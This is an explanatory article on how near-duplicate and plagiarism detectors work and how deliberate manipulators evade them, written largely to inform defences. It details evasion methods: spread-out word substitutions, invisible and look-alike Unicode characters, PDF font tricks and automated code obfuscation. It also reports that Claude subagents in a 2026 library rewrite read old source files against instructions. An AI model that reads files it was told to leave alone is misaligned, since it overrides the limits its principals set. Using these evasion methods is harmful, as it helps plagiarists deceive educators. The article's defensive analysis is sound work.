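# Robustness of Near-Duplicate and Plagiarism Detectors to Deliberate Manipulation

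## How detectors decide that two submissions are near-duplicates

A near-duplicate is an item that shares most of its content with another item without being identical to it. Examples include a web page that differs from its mirror only in an advertisement, an essay with a few reworded sentences, and a smaller copy of a photograph. Near-duplicate detectors look for such pairs in collections too large to check by hand. Search engines use them to keep copies out of their indexes, companies that train AI models use them to reduce repetition in training data, and universities use them to detect plagiarism. The detector compares a submission, the item being checked, with a reference set of earlier items. The submitter is whoever is responsible for the submission.

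Much of the technology for detecting near-duplicates dates from the web of the 1990s. In *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents*, Broder (2000) recalls a colleague at the early search engine AltaVista complaining that half the first page of results was often variants of one document. Estimates at the time put duplicates and near-duplicates at 30 to 45% of the web. Some came from spammers, and others from innocent mirroring or crawler errors. The engineers worried mainly about scale.

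Detectors still use much the same stages as earlier systems. A detector reads the file, reduces it to plain content, and cuts that content into small features. It condenses the features into a fingerprint, a short summary that is similar for similar items. Candidate retrieval, a fast search over the fingerprints, then selects the few earlier items worth comparing closely. The detector compares each of these with the submission and flags the pair if its similarity score reaches a matching threshold. Many systems then group flagged pairs, and a person should review any flag that could hurt someone. If one stage misses a copy, the later stages usually never examine it.

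### From a file to a set of shingles

How a detector reads each file determines which differences count. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues (1997) stripped HTML formatting and converted every word to lower case, so pages that differed only in formatting or capitalization became identical. Detectors for source code usually also discard comments and variable names.

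The detector next needs pieces that it can count. The usual choice for text is the shingle, a run of consecutive words (or letters) of fixed length. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, takes the line "a rose is a rose is a rose". It has eight words and therefore five four-word runs, but two of those repeat earlier ones, which leaves three distinct shingles. Once each document is a set of shingles, the detector can score a pair by its Jaccard similarity:

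J = shared shingles / all distinct shingles in the two documents together

The score runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical sets. For the rose line and "a rose is a flower which is a rose", J is 0.60 with single words as shingles, 0.50 with pairs and 0.43 with triples. Longer shingles are stricter because they also test word order. Shingles that are too short give high scores to documents with little in common, while shingles that are too long give low scores to lightly revised copies. Broder and his colleagues used shingles of ten words for the web. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a corpus of Somali web text, uses three words, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), on building multilingual training data, uses five characters.

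Jaccard similarity has a blind spot that matters for plagiarism. Suppose a student pastes a 100-word passage, unaltered, into a 2,000-word essay. With five-word shingles the passage contributes 96 of the essay's 1,996 shingles, so J is about 0.05 and the pair looks unrelated. Broder therefore defined a second measure, containment, which divides the shared shingles by those of one document alone. The containment of the passage in the essay is 1. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check of this kind for keeping test questions out of an AI model's training data: the developer drops any training document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in a test item, however long the document is. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

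### A hundred words, and where the changes fall

A 100-word passage in which no five-word run occurs twice has 96 distinct five-word shingles, one starting at each word from the first to the 96th. Replacing one word in the middle with a word that appears nowhere else in the passage changes the five shingles that contain it. The two versions share 91 shingles and have 96 + 5 = 101 distinct shingles between them, so their Jaccard similarity J is 91/101, or about 0.90. Most detectors would correctly flag the pair.

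Replacing every fifth word instead puts exactly one replacement in any five consecutive words, so the two versions share no five-word shingles and J is 0. Yet 80 of the 100 words are unchanged and in the same positions, and a reader comparing the versions side by side would see the copying at once.

J depends on where the edits fall as well as how many there are. Replacing ten adjacent words in the middle of the passage changes 14 shingles, which leaves J at 82/110, about 0.75. If the ten replacements are spread evenly through the passage, each changes five different shingles, 50 in all, and J falls to 46/146, about 0.32.

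Accidental differences between near-duplicates tend to be bunched together. Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007), in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, describe near-duplicate web pages as differing in a small portion of the page, such as advertisements, counters or timestamps. A method that compares runs of words (shingles) handles such differences well, so it will do well in experiments on web pages. Those results are weak evidence that it resists deliberate manipulation, because a submitter who knows the shingle length can place each edit where it disrupts the most matches.

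### Four kinds of fingerprint

Storing every shingle of every document takes too much space, and comparing them all takes too long, so detectors store and compare short fingerprints instead. Similar documents need to have similar fingerprints. An ordinary cryptographic hash, the kind software uses to check that a download arrived intact, can therefore find only exact copies, because it is designed so that a tiny change in the input gives an unrelated output.

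MinHash estimates J from a short list of numbers. A single hash function assigns every shingle in both documents an effectively random number, and the detector keeps only the smallest number from each document. These two minimums agree with probability J. Broder's short proof pools the distinct shingles of both documents. Each shingle is equally likely to have the smallest number in the pool, and the minimums agree only if the shingle that has it occurs in both documents. The probability of agreement is therefore the fraction of the pool that occurs in both documents, which is J by definition. One trial gives only a yes or a no, so the detector repeats the procedure with perhaps 100 different hash functions and counts the agreements. In an example from Tan (2021), in *BCD*, 18 of 64 numbers agree, so the estimate is 18/64, or 0.28. With k functions the standard error is √(J(1−J)/k), which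 *SomaliWeb v1* calculates as about 0.06 for J = 0.5 and k = 64.

With 64 hash functions, MinHash would estimate J at 0.90, plus or minus about 0.04, for the passage with one changed word, and at practically zero for the passage with every fifth word replaced. Adding more hash functions would not help with the second passage, because the estimate is already accurate and the edits lowered J itself.

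SimHash, introduced by Charikar in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (2002), reduces a document to a single string of bits. In the version Google used, described by Manku and colleagues, 64 counters start at zero, and the algorithm hashes each feature of the document, such as a word or phrase, to 64 bits. Where a bit is 1, it adds the feature's weight to the matching counter, and where the bit is 0, it subtracts the weight. At the end, each positive counter becomes a 1 and each negative counter a 0. Every feature changes every counter, but a bit flips only when its counter's total crosses zero. Turati, Kubicek and colleagues show this in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (2023) with five-bit hashes of two lists of three websites. The lists differ by one website, which changes all five totals but reverses the sign of only the third.

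Unlike MinHash, which considers only whether a shingle is present, SimHash uses weights, so a rare word can count for more than a common one. It estimates the angle between two documents, each treated as a list of feature weights. Charikar showed that any given bit of their fingerprints agrees with probability 1 − θ/π, where θ is that angle in radians. Documents with no features in common are at a right angle, so they should differ in about 32 of 64 bits. Manku and colleagues, working with 8 billion pages, chose a limit of three differing bits. At that limit, about three quarters of the flagged pairs were real near-duplicates, and the method found about three quarters of the near-duplicates in the sample.

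This method does only slightly better on the 100-word passage. Suppose the features are single words, all distinct and equally weighted. The version with every fifth word replaced is then about 37 degrees from the original, and Charikar's formula predicts about 13 differing bits. That is far fewer than expected by chance, but still well above a limit of three.

A perceptual hash does a similar job for images. A common method shrinks the picture, breaks it down into wave patterns from coarse to fine, keeps only the coarsest and records each as a bit. The resulting hash roughly captures the layout of light and dark. The detector then counts the bits that differ between two hashes, which is called the Hamming distance. *Dataset Collections* (2026), which screens collections of medical images for duplicates, uses 4,096-bit hashes and notes that copies with only minor processing differences can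 stay close together. Mirroring or cropping changes the coarse layout far more than compression or resizing does. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), which built an open set of 103.8 million images for training image generators, found that flips, crops and colour shifts could push a copy as far from its original as an unrelated picture, so no threshold reliably separated altered copies from unrelated pictures.

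They therefore added an embedding, a list of numbers computed for each item by a neural network trained to place similar items close together. Their network, trained specifically to recognise copied images, produces 512 numbers per picture, and the score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Removing repeated web addresses and perceptual-hash matches had already cut about 21.6 million images. The embedding found another 5.22 million at a threshold of 0.75. The team inspected pairs by hand and found that those above the threshold were consistently crops, flips, colour shifts or watermarked copies, while those below it were related but distinct, such as different frames from one series.

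Text embeddings work on the same principle and can place a paraphrase near its source even when the two share no five-word sequence. They can also place independent essays on the same question near each other, which is a problem when a whole class answers one question.

### Retrieving, comparing and flagging

Comparing every pair of documents is infeasible for large collections. Broder and colleagues estimated that 30 million web pages would require about a quadrillion comparisons. Instead, they kept a sample of each page's shingles, sorted all the sampled shingles together so that pages with a shingle in common appeared next to each other, and scored only those pairs. They also discarded any shingle that occurred in more than 1,000 documents. Nearly all of these were machine-generated boilerplate, such as shared headers and footers, which could make unrelated pages look alike.

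Newer systems retrieve candidates from the fingerprints themselves. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* splits 112 MinHash values into 14 groups of eight and treats two documents as candidates if they agree on every value in at least one group. Aubin and colleagues fetch the 64 nearest neighbours of each image from an index of embeddings.

Detectors vary in how thoroughly they compare the pairs that the first search finds. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* relies on the MinHash estimate, with a threshold of 0.8. *SomaliWeb v1* uses the same threshold but computes J exactly from the shingles. Reflection AI instead computes an edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one document into the other. By that measure, the passage with every fifth word replaced is still 80% the same as the original, because only 20 of its 100 words were substituted. But if the first search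 uses five-word shingles, the two versions share none, so the pair never reaches the edit-distance check. A strict second stage can reject innocent pairs that the first stage flagged, but it cannot recover copies that the first stage missed.

Reflection AI also skips the edit-distance check for some very long documents and highly repetitive groups, and openly accepts some false matches in exchange for speed. This is sensible for training data, where a false match removes one document among billions, but it would be hard to defend if each match led to a misconduct hearing.

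The选择 of threshold trades missed copies against false alarms. Tan measured this tradeoff on 893,116 pairs of functions from versions of the Mirai malware built for nine types of processor. Tan counted a pair as a true match if the two functions had the same name, which gave 3,473 true matches.

| MinHash threshold | Same-name pairs flagged | Other pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 92.6% | 37.9% |
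| 0.50 | 79.1% | 6.6% |
| 0.80 | 32.1% | 0.4% |

The small error rates in the right-hand column still produce many false flags, because pairs with different names outnumber the true matches by more than 250 to one. At a threshold of 0.50, the 6.6% rate produces roughly 59,000 false flags, against about 2,700 correct ones. Even at 0.80, false flags outnumber correct ones by about three to one. Matching code across processors is unusually hard, and some functions with different names may really be alike, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for essays. But in any large collection nearly all pairs are unrelated, so even a small error rate on those pairs can produce far more false flags than correct ones.

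### Groups, and what a match means

Detectors commonly link each flagged pair and treat all documents connected by links, directly or through intermediaries, as one group. This is a form of single-linkage clustering, because one sufficiently similar pair is enough to join two groups. With a threshold of 0.5, it produced 3.6 million groups containing 12.3 million documents from the 30 million AltaVista pages. Broder pointed out that documents linked through a chain may not resemble each other. For example, each draft of a paper may closely resemble the one before, while draft 100 has little in common with the first. Pipelines for training data typically keep one member of each group, which in *SomaliWeb v1* is the longest, and delete the others without human review.

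At a university or journal, a person has to review the submissions because the score measures overlap, not plagiarism. Plagiarism means presenting someone else's work as one's own, and deciding whether that happened requires information the detector lacks, such as whether the submitter cited the source or the teacher handed out a template. A properly quoted passage matches its source perfectly, and two honest solutions to a narrow programming exercise can match each other perfectly too. But a translated essay may share no shingles with the original that its submitter copied.

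Universities often buy detectors of AI-written text together with plagiarism detectors, but the two work differently. A detector of AI-written text examines a submission by itself for statistical signs that a machine wrote it, and needs no source document. It has no reason to flag an essay copied word for word from a human author's book, which a plagiarism detector will match if its reference set includes the book. An essay newly generated by a language model may match nothing in the reference set.

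## What a manipulating submitter wants, knows and can change

The weaknesses of near-duplicate detectors matter only if someone has a reason and the means to exploit them. Security researchers use a threat model to describe what such a person wants, knows and can do. A claim that a detector is robust means little without a threat model, because a detector that stops a hurried student may fail against a malware author who has a copy of the detector.

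In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) proposed a framework that suits near-duplicate detectors well. They wrote it for clustering because security companies were clustering malware samples, and attackers could add their own samples to the collection.

### Goals

The most familiar goal is to escape a match, as when a student hands in a classmate's program and hopes the detector won't pair the two. A malware author may instead want to hide a new sample in a group that analysts already consider harmless. A saboteur may want to make the groups less reliable for everyone. Someone with a grudge may want other people's work to match, so that an innocent person faces an accusation or a pipeline deletes a rival's item as a duplicate.

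Biggio and colleagues call an attack targeted if it affects only particular items, and indiscriminate if it could affect any of them. They also distinguish integrity violations, which change how the system treats particular items while leaving its other results largely intact, from availability violations, which make the results so bad that the system is no longer useful. Escaping a match and hiding in a group violate integrity, and both work best if nobody notices. Wrecking the groups violates availability. False matches can violate either, since one planted match may ruin one student's term while the detector works normally for everyone else, but thousands would overwhelm the reviewers. The framework also includes privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts information about other users from the groups.

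Biggio and colleagues use "obfuscation" to mean hiding items in an existing group. Plagiarism researchers use it more broadly, for any edits that hide copying while keeping the meaning or behaviour of the original.

### Knowledge

An attacker may know a text detector's data (for example, the essays in the reference set), its features (five-word shingles), its algorithm (the grouping method) or its parameters (the matching threshold). A white-box attacker knows the detector's internals, while a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. Biggio and colleagues analyse the worst case, where the attacker knows everything, but consider partial knowledge more realistic. An attacker who can't see the data can often collect similar data from the same source.

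How much a submitter needs to know depends on the goal. To hide in a group or merge two groups, an attacker needs a fair idea of what the groups contain. A plagiarist needs to know much less, because the most important score compares the submission with its source, and the plagiarist has both. JPlag, one of the two detectors most widely used in programming courses, is open source, so a student can run it at home on just those two programs.

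The student still has to guess what similarity score would look innocent. *Mitigating Automated Obfuscation Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detection Systems* (Sağlam, 2025) points out that an attacker usually doesn't know how similar unrelated solutions to the same assignment are, and so tends to aim for a very low score to be safe. This requires more editing than necessary, which creates more chances to break something.

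Mohus and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, reviewed 86 papers on attacks against systems that learn from unlabelled data, including clustering systems. They found that the attacker's knowledge greatly affects how well an attack works. A success rate from a white-box experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a student who never sees a score could evade a detector. A detector that withstands black-box tests may also still fail once its code leaks.

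### Capability

Capability covers how many items the attacker can submit and how far each can be altered. Biggio and colleagues combine it with goals and knowledge in one optimisation problem:

maximise E[g(A′; θ)], with A′ chosen from Ω(A)

Here A is the set of items the attacker starts with, Ω(A) contains every altered version of A the attacker can produce, and A′ is the version the attacker picks. The symbol θ stands for the facts about the detector and its data, and E averages over whatever the attacker is unsure of. The function g measures how close the outcome comes to the attacker's goal.

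An attacker who wants to damage the grouping starts with no items and may create up to m new ones. The function g then measures how much the grouping of everyone else's items has changed, for instance by counting pairs that are together in one version and apart in the other. An attacker who wants to hide existing items may move each one by at most a fixed distance, and g increases as the result gets closer to a chosen grouping in which the other items stay in their original groups. Mohus and Li found that most attacks in their review limit alterations by a distance of this kind.

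A student usually hands in one item, while a spammer or malware author can send thousands and tolerate most of them being blocked. Attackers have a further advantage if they can query the detector before the submission counts. The plagiarism service Turnitin returns similarity reports at once for the first three submissions, if the instructor allows it, and after 24 hours for each later one, according to the University of Dundee's student guide *Resubmit your document*. Neither instructors nor Turnitin's staff can shorten that wait, according to Turnitin's *Similarity Report generation after resubmission*. Turnitin's writing product Clarity lets students submit up to three times in 24 hours if the instructor has enabled resubmission.

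Under the Dundee rules, a student who starts a week before the deadline could collect about ten reports. That is enough to find out whether a rewrite worked, but too few for software that checks the score after every small edit. A detector that runs on the student's own computer has no such limit, so it suits an adaptive attacker, who designs each attempt around the detector and its defences, or around the results of earlier attempts.

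### What the defender does not know

In *Mitigating Obfuscation Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detectors via Subsequence Merging*, Sağlam, Niehues and colleagues describe the typical attacker in a programming course as a student who has a classmate's solution, with or without the classmate's consent. The instructor has both programs, so the student tries to make them look as different as possible without changing what they do.

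The instructor knows far less about the attack than the copier does. The instructor doesn't know which programs are copies, what technique a copier used, which parts the copier changed, or even whether anyone tampered with anything. Sağlam and colleagues conclude that building detectors that tolerate tampering is more effective than searching for signs of it.

An extra debugging statement might be there to break up a match, but honest programmers often add them too. Sağlam therefore argues that such a difference between two programs isn't evidence of obfuscation.

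Teachers may not read the code that students submit. Devore-McDonald and Berger (2020), in *Mossad*, asked computer science teachers how much student code they inspected by hand. In a Twitter poll with 128 respondents, 65% said almost none, while in a longer survey with 50 respondents, 65% said almost all. Both groups were self-selected, so neither figure is a good estimate for the profession. Most of the survey respondents who inspected little code looked only at pairs that the detector Moss had scored highly, so a copy that got past Moss would probably get past them too.

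### The altered copy must still serve its purpose

A plagiarist could get a similarity score of zero by handing in random characters, but the submission also has to earn a grade. A program has to run and pass its tests, and an essay has to answer the question in readable prose. Altered malware must still infect computers, and a stolen photograph must still look good enough to use. Devore-McDonald and Berger add that student code must remain readable, because a spot check would expose an obviously scrambled program.

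Sağlam sorts tools that edit programs automatically by how strictly they keep to this limit. Some check that the altered program behaves exactly as before. Others, including language models simply told to restructure the code, are meant to preserve behaviour but don't guarantee it. A third group, by design, allows some wrong behaviour to get a lower similarity score, which may suit a student who only needs to pass.

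The limit matters more because the edits have to be spread out. If a student alters only the first quarter of a program, the other three quarters still match, so the similarity can't fall below 75%. To lower it further, the student has to change code throughout the program, including parts they may not understand.

Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Minds*, gave first-semester students at universities in Germany and Sweden a working Java program for the game Dots and Boxes and told them to make it unrecognisable without breaking it. The students could use any method and run 23 automatic tests as they worked. The 35 altered programs had a median JPlag similarity to the original of 79% at the German university and 70% at the Swedish one, while independently written solutions were never more than 26% alike. Only three altered programs scored below 26%, and only one of the 35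 combined low similarity with correct behaviour. Several of the least similar programs passed only the basic tests.

The study shows that it is hard to get a low similarity score and keep the program working, even for students with access to language models. The participants were volunteers who received snacks for a single session, and they were stronger than their classmates on average, so the study can't show what a desperate student would do with a week.

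Saboteurs largely escape this constraint, because an item sent only to damage the grouping needs no function of its own. In Biggio and colleagues' framework, such an item only has to lie within the normal range of the data. A collection that accepts anything from anyone is therefore more exposed to sabotage than a class in which every submission receives a grade.

### When cheating is cheaper than working

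By the usual classroom test, a detector only has to take more effort to defeat than the assignment takes to do (Sağlam and Schmid, 2025, *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*). For years most teachers assumed that detectors passed this test. Sherlock's author told Devore-McDonald and Berger that students who could get past that detector, or past JPlag or Moss, "can program to a good standard already".

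Automated tools now let a submitter with almost no expertise disguise a copied program with little effort, although writing such a tool does take expertise. Devore-McDonald and Berger's program, Mossad, inserts harmless statements into the copy until its similarity score is low enough, and can finish within minutes.

Sağlam and Schmid measured how much more work an attacker must do when the detector has better defences. They ran Mossad on 20 short student programs, ten from each of two assignments, until JPlag's score fell to 25%. They then repeated the attack with two defences switched on, one that removes useless statements before comparison and one that rejoins broken matches.

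| Median for each assignment | Ordinary JPlag | Both defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 24 and 48 minutes | 110 and 190 minutes |
| Growth in program size | 87% and 101% | 317% and 331% |

Sağlam and Schmid conclude that the attack had become more tedious than the assignment. The running times only weakly support this, because a student can leave a computer running overnight. The growth in program size is a more convincing drawback. A program four times as long as it should be looks odd to anyone who opens it, and a simple length check would catch it even if nobody did. The attack also stopped before similarity fell to the 10 to 15% that is usual for unrelated programs, and reaching that level would take even longer.

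Maisch and colleagues measured human time instead. Their participants worked for between 15 minutes and three hours, and every copy that scored below 50% took at least an hour. But the researchers didn't record how long an honest solution takes. The original programs had about 340 to 380 lines, and a beginner might well need more than three hours to write one. If so, even slow copying would have saved time for the one student who succeeded.

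Language models complicate the comparison further because they can both disguise a copy and write a new solution. In Sağlam and Schmid's experiments, GPT-4, now a very old model, produced no valid result in over 50 attempts to disguise three programs of more than 300 lines. The programs it wrote from scratch often failed to meet the assignment's requirements.

A 2026 dispute shows how far those limits have moved. Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, describes using Claude to rewrite chardet, a software library that Blanchard maintains, partly to drop a licence that had kept it out of Python's standard library. Blanchard reports almost no similarity between the old and new code on three independent measures. Claude had the old version in its training data, and some of its subagents read old source files against instructions. Blanchard denies that the new version derives from the old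 one, and Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of the licence, who saw no basis so far for requiring the old terms. The case shows that a maintainer can now have an entire library rewritten with a near-zero similarity score, and that the person under suspicion can run the similarity measures too, though it doesn't establish copying.

### Sources outside the reference set

The easiest way to evade a detector may be to copy from a source missing from its collection. A detector can match a submission only to items it holds, so a student who copies word for word from a printed book, a private code repository or another university's essays may go undetected. The student doesn't need to know about shingles or thresholds, and lowering the threshold doesn't help because the detector has no source to compare with the submission.

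Translation can similarly hide copying even if the source is in the set, since the two versions may share no shingles. The equivalent for programs is rewriting a solution in another programming language, and Sağlam leaves detection across languages to future work. Work written to order is even harder to detect, and Devore-McDonald and Berger exclude it from their threat model because the hired author's original is unavailable to any detector.

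A solution newly generated by a language model has no single source, and researchers disagree about whether handing one in counts as plagiarism. For programming assignments, *Same Same But Different* (2025), a study of defences for plagiarism detectors, suggests that instructors add AI-generated solutions to the submissions before running the check. This can help the detector find generated submissions because programs from one model tend to resemble each other. For three assignments, Sağlam and Schmid found median similarities of 20 to 33% between pairs of GPT-4 programs, compared with 0 to 6% between pairs of human ones. They also ranked 220,780 pairs by similarity with both defences on, and 45 of the 50 generated programs appeared in the top 158 pairs.

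However, all 50 came from the same model. An instructor has to guess which model a student used, and a student can ask for a less typical solution. A detector broad enough to flag any program that does the same job would also flag honest students, because all correct solutions do the same job.

### Where each stage is exposed

An attack surface is the part of a system that an attacker can influence. Some detectors reduce programs to a sequence of structural tokens. Sağlam and colleagues identify that sequence as the only attack surface during comparison, so renaming variables has no effect. Across the whole pipeline, the submitter can influence more than the token sequence.

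| Stage | Attack surface | Attacker's goal | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | Choice of source: unindexed, translated, commissioned or newly generated | Leave nothing to match | A good guess at what the set lacks |
| Reading the file | Characters and formatting that software and people read differently | Hide copied content from the detector | Control of the file; some idea of how the detector reads it |
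| Cutting into features | Placement of edits among words or code tokens | Break up shared runs | Rough length of the runs |
| Fingerprinting | Small changes that alter the fingerprint | Escape a match, or cause a false one | A copy of the fingerprint method, or repeated answers |
| Candidate retrieval | Features that decide which pairs the detector compares | Keep the source off the shortlist | Knowledge of the index, or repeated answers |
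| Scoring and threshold | Total amount and spread of editing | Finish below the threshold | The source and a copy of the detector, or several similarity reports |
| Grouping | Extra items placed inside or between groups | Hide an item, or split and merge groups | Several submissions; some knowledge of the other items |
| Human review | Readability of the copy; number of false flags | Pass a spot check, exhaust reviewers or get someone else accused | Ability to submit; for false flags, a way to cause matches |

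## Text: hidden characters, paraphrase and rewriting by language models

A text detector compares the character codes stored in a file, while a reader sees the shapes that a font draws for those codes. A submitter who changes the codes but not the visible text can hand in a word-for-word copy that looks normal to a teacher and matches nothing in the reference set. This avoids the loss of quality that evasion usually causes. Rewording the source is harder to counter, because cleaning the file cannot restore the original words.

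### Look-alike and invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives each character in the world's writing systems its own number, includes many characters that look the same. The Latin letter a and its Cyrillic counterpart usually look identical but have different numbers. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes four ways to alter stored text with little or no visible change. An attacker can swap letters for look-alikes, add invisible characters (the paper's own title contains 1,000), use control characters to display text in a different order from how it is stored, or add letters followed by codes that delete them on screen.

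A detector that counts five-word shingles treats a word containing a hidden character as a different word. Replacing every fifth word of the earlier 100-word passage cut its Jaccard similarity to zero, but readers could see the 20 changes. Inserting one hidden character into each of those 20 words also cuts the similarity to zero, without visibly changing the text.

Neural networks have the same weakness. Boucher and colleagues found that one hidden character could significantly worsen the output of translation systems and other language software, and that three could break most of the models they tested. Embeddings come from similar networks, so replacing shingles with embeddings doesn't solve the problem.

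Search engines' defences against hidden characters and similar manipulations have been uneven. Before Boucher, Pajola and colleagues warned Google, a search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, while the same words with 250 invisible characters added returned none. For *Boosting Big Brother* (2023), they later put altered copies of Wikipedia articles online and searched for them by their ordinary titles. Google usually found the copies that contained either of two kinds of invisible character, but it was not robust to a third kind, to look-alike characters or to reordered text. Bing had little or no defence against any of them. The paper also reports that the attack works on plagiarism detection models.

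These tricks still work in some systems. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters, found that invisible and look-alike characters survived delivery by text message and looked normal on both Android phones and iPhones. The tricks also take little skill. *A Survey of Plagiarism Detection Systems* (2022) notes that websites present them as mere tips and that any text editor with find-and-replace can carry them out.

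### Cleaning the characters

Three of the four tricks are simple to counter. Before cutting the text into shingles, a detector can remove invisible characters, carry out any deletions encoded in the text and put the text into the order in which a reader sees it. Some invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as controlling how letters join in Persian, but removing them does not hurt honest writers if the detector cleans the reference set in the same way.

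Look-alike letters are harder to handle. Unicode normalisation, a standard clean-up step in text software, merges different encodings of the same character, such as an é stored as one code or as an e plus an accent, but it doesn't merge the Latin and Cyrillic a, because they are different letters. A detector that only normalises its text will therefore still miss Cyrillic letters swapped for Latin ones, the most familiar form of the trick.

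Unicode's Technical Standard 39, last updated in August (Unicode, 2026), covers look-alike characters. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes the two lists that come with it, one of characters that fonts should draw identically and one of characters that people commonly confuse. Software can use the second list to turn each text into what the standard calls a skeleton, in which all the look-alikes of a letter become the same letter. UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Security Overview* gives the example of "paypal.com" written with a Cyrillic a, which has the same skeleton as the real address. A detector can compare skeletons and keep the original text for people to read.

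Skeletons occasionally merge different words. The list treats "m" and "rn" as confusable, so "modem" and "modern" get the same skeleton. This does little harm when a match needs a run of five or ten words, but it could matter for short items such as titles. The list also can't cover every lookalike pair in every font.

Unusual characters are weak evidence of cheating. *SilverSpeak* (2024), a study of look-alikes and detectors of AI-written text, points out that scientific articles are full of legitimate Greek symbols. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) adds that many languages routinely mix scripts, and that some fonts make the substituted letters visible. A Latin-script word with one Cyrillic letter deserves a closer look, but the writer may have pasted it from a badly converted document. The safest policy is to clean every submission before matching it, then judge the resulting match.

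### PDFs that display one text and store another

A PDF can include its own fonts, and each font determines which shape appears for each character code. The file can therefore store nonsense that displays as a readable essay. In 2010 James Heather, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, showed that such a file could get any amount of copied text past Turnitin. *Plagiarism software can be beaten by simple tech tricks* (Fearn, 2011) describes Heather's three methods in general terms. Two break the link between the stored codes and the letters on the page, and the third replaces the letters with drawn curves, which leaves no text to extract. Heather argued that requiring Word files wouldn't help, because students could convert the doctored PDF to Word. Turnitin replied that the methods required a high level of technical skill and that it was working to detect them.

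A similarity score of zero might look suspicious, since even honest papers share common phrases with other work. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) therefore scrambled only part of the text in ten published papers, adjusting the amount to bring Turnitin's score to between 5 and 15%. An alarm for unusually low scores would not catch such a file.

Heather's remedy was optical character recognition (OCR), in which software reads the letters from an image of the page. The method is general because it ignores the stored character codes. Boucher and colleagues tested it on a translation system with 500 altered sentences for each type of trick. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. But OCR also misreads unaltered text, and it lowered the system's ordinary translation score by 6.2%. One misread word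 changes every shingle that contains it, so if OCR misreads one word in 50, about a tenth of five-word shingles will be wrong. A detector can limit the effect of these errors by checking both the extracted text and the OCR text against the reference set.

Markwood and colleagues proposed a check that requires less computation. A paper may contain 50,000 to 75,000 characters, but only 100 to 2,000 distinct ones, counting each character once per font. Their software draws each of these once, reads the drawing with OCR and compares the result with the stored character code. OCR sometimes mistakes an unusual letter for a common one, such as the Icelandic þ for a p, so the software also keeps a list of similar characters to prevent false alarms. The researchers found this more accurate and faster than running OCR on whole pages.

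The font check covers only one kind of trick. It can't examine an essay submitted as a picture, and it passes invisible text whose letters are otherwise normal. *Invisible Ink* (Wermelinger, 2025) lists four ways to hide such text in a PDF: making it fully transparent, setting its font size to zero, coloring it white on a white page, or placing an image over it. This hidden text can lower a similarity score by making the submission seem longer and more original than it is.

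| Trick | Cleaning characters | Checking fonts | OCR of whole pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, reordering, deletions | Stops it | No help | Stops it |
| Look-alike letters | Stops those on the list | Partial help | Stops most |
| Font that displays different letters | No help | Stops it | Stops it |
| Essay as an image or as curves | No help | No help | Stops it |
| Extra text that readers can't see | No help | No help | Stops it |

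The long-standing argument against using OCR on whole pages is that it takes too many resources. *A Survey of Plagiarism Detection Systems* found that most detectors ignored images for this reason. Turnitin has a partial substitute. It says its software checks a paper's length and word count, and flags an essay inserted as a picture.

In *Exploiting PDF Obfuscation in LLMs, arXiv, and More*, Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested altered fonts on six AI platforms that accept PDFs. Most of the platforms that extracted the stored text misread the files, while those that used OCR read them correctly. The published tests of Turnitin are many years old, so it may no longer be vulnerable. A university can check by submitting a few altered files. If the stored and visible text differ, staff should ask for an explanation before alleging misconduct, since faulty PDF software can also garble text.

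### A scale of rewording

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as pieces of language that have the same meaning but may use different words and structures. They can have no words in common at all, as with "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do". Most copying involves less change than that, and different signals survive at different points on the scale. Take an invented sentence from a source:

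*The survey of 412 nurses found that night shifts doubled the rate of medication errors (Okafor 2019).*

The easiest disguise is to replace words with synonyms, as in *The poll of 412 nurses showed that night shifts doubled the frequency of medication mistakes (Okafor 2019).* Four substitutions leave only one of the original five-word runs intact, "that night shifts doubled the". The number, the citation, most of the distinctive words and the word order survive. Schneier, in *The Effectiveness of Plagiarism Detection Software*, quotes an account of an author who copied this way, changing "cellar of store" to "basement of shop".

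Restructuring the sentence removes the last run of words it shared with the original: *In Okafor's 2019 survey, 412 nurses made medication errors twice as often on night shifts.* A detector that counts individual words, in any order, can still find "medication", "nurses" and "412".

A language model asked for a thorough rewrite might produce this: *Hospitals that staff their wards overnight should expect more mistakes with drugs: among some four hundred nurses, the rate roughly doubled.* This version omits the exact figure, the citation and most of the distinctive words but keeps the finding, so a detector needs some way to compare meaning.

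| Rewording | Five-word runs | Rare words | Numbers and citations | Meaning | Order of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps | Few, if the swaps are spread out | Most | Nearly all | Kept | Kept |
| Restructured sentences | Very few | Most | Most | Kept | Mostly kept |
| Paragraph rewritten by a model | Almost none | Often many | Varies | Mostly kept | Often kept within the paragraph |
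| Several sources merged by a model | Almost none | Often many | Numbers are a weak clue | Partly kept | Probably lost |

Older detectors struggled even with the entries near the top of this table. In 2010, HTW Berlin, a university that had tested plagiarism software since 2004, found that many systems could detect exact copies at best. People aren't reliable either. In experiments in Wahle's thesis, human judges reached 78.4% accuracy at spotting plagiarism in Wikipedia text and 55.7% in scientific papers. Language models trained on different types of paraphrase reached 89.6% and 66.5%.

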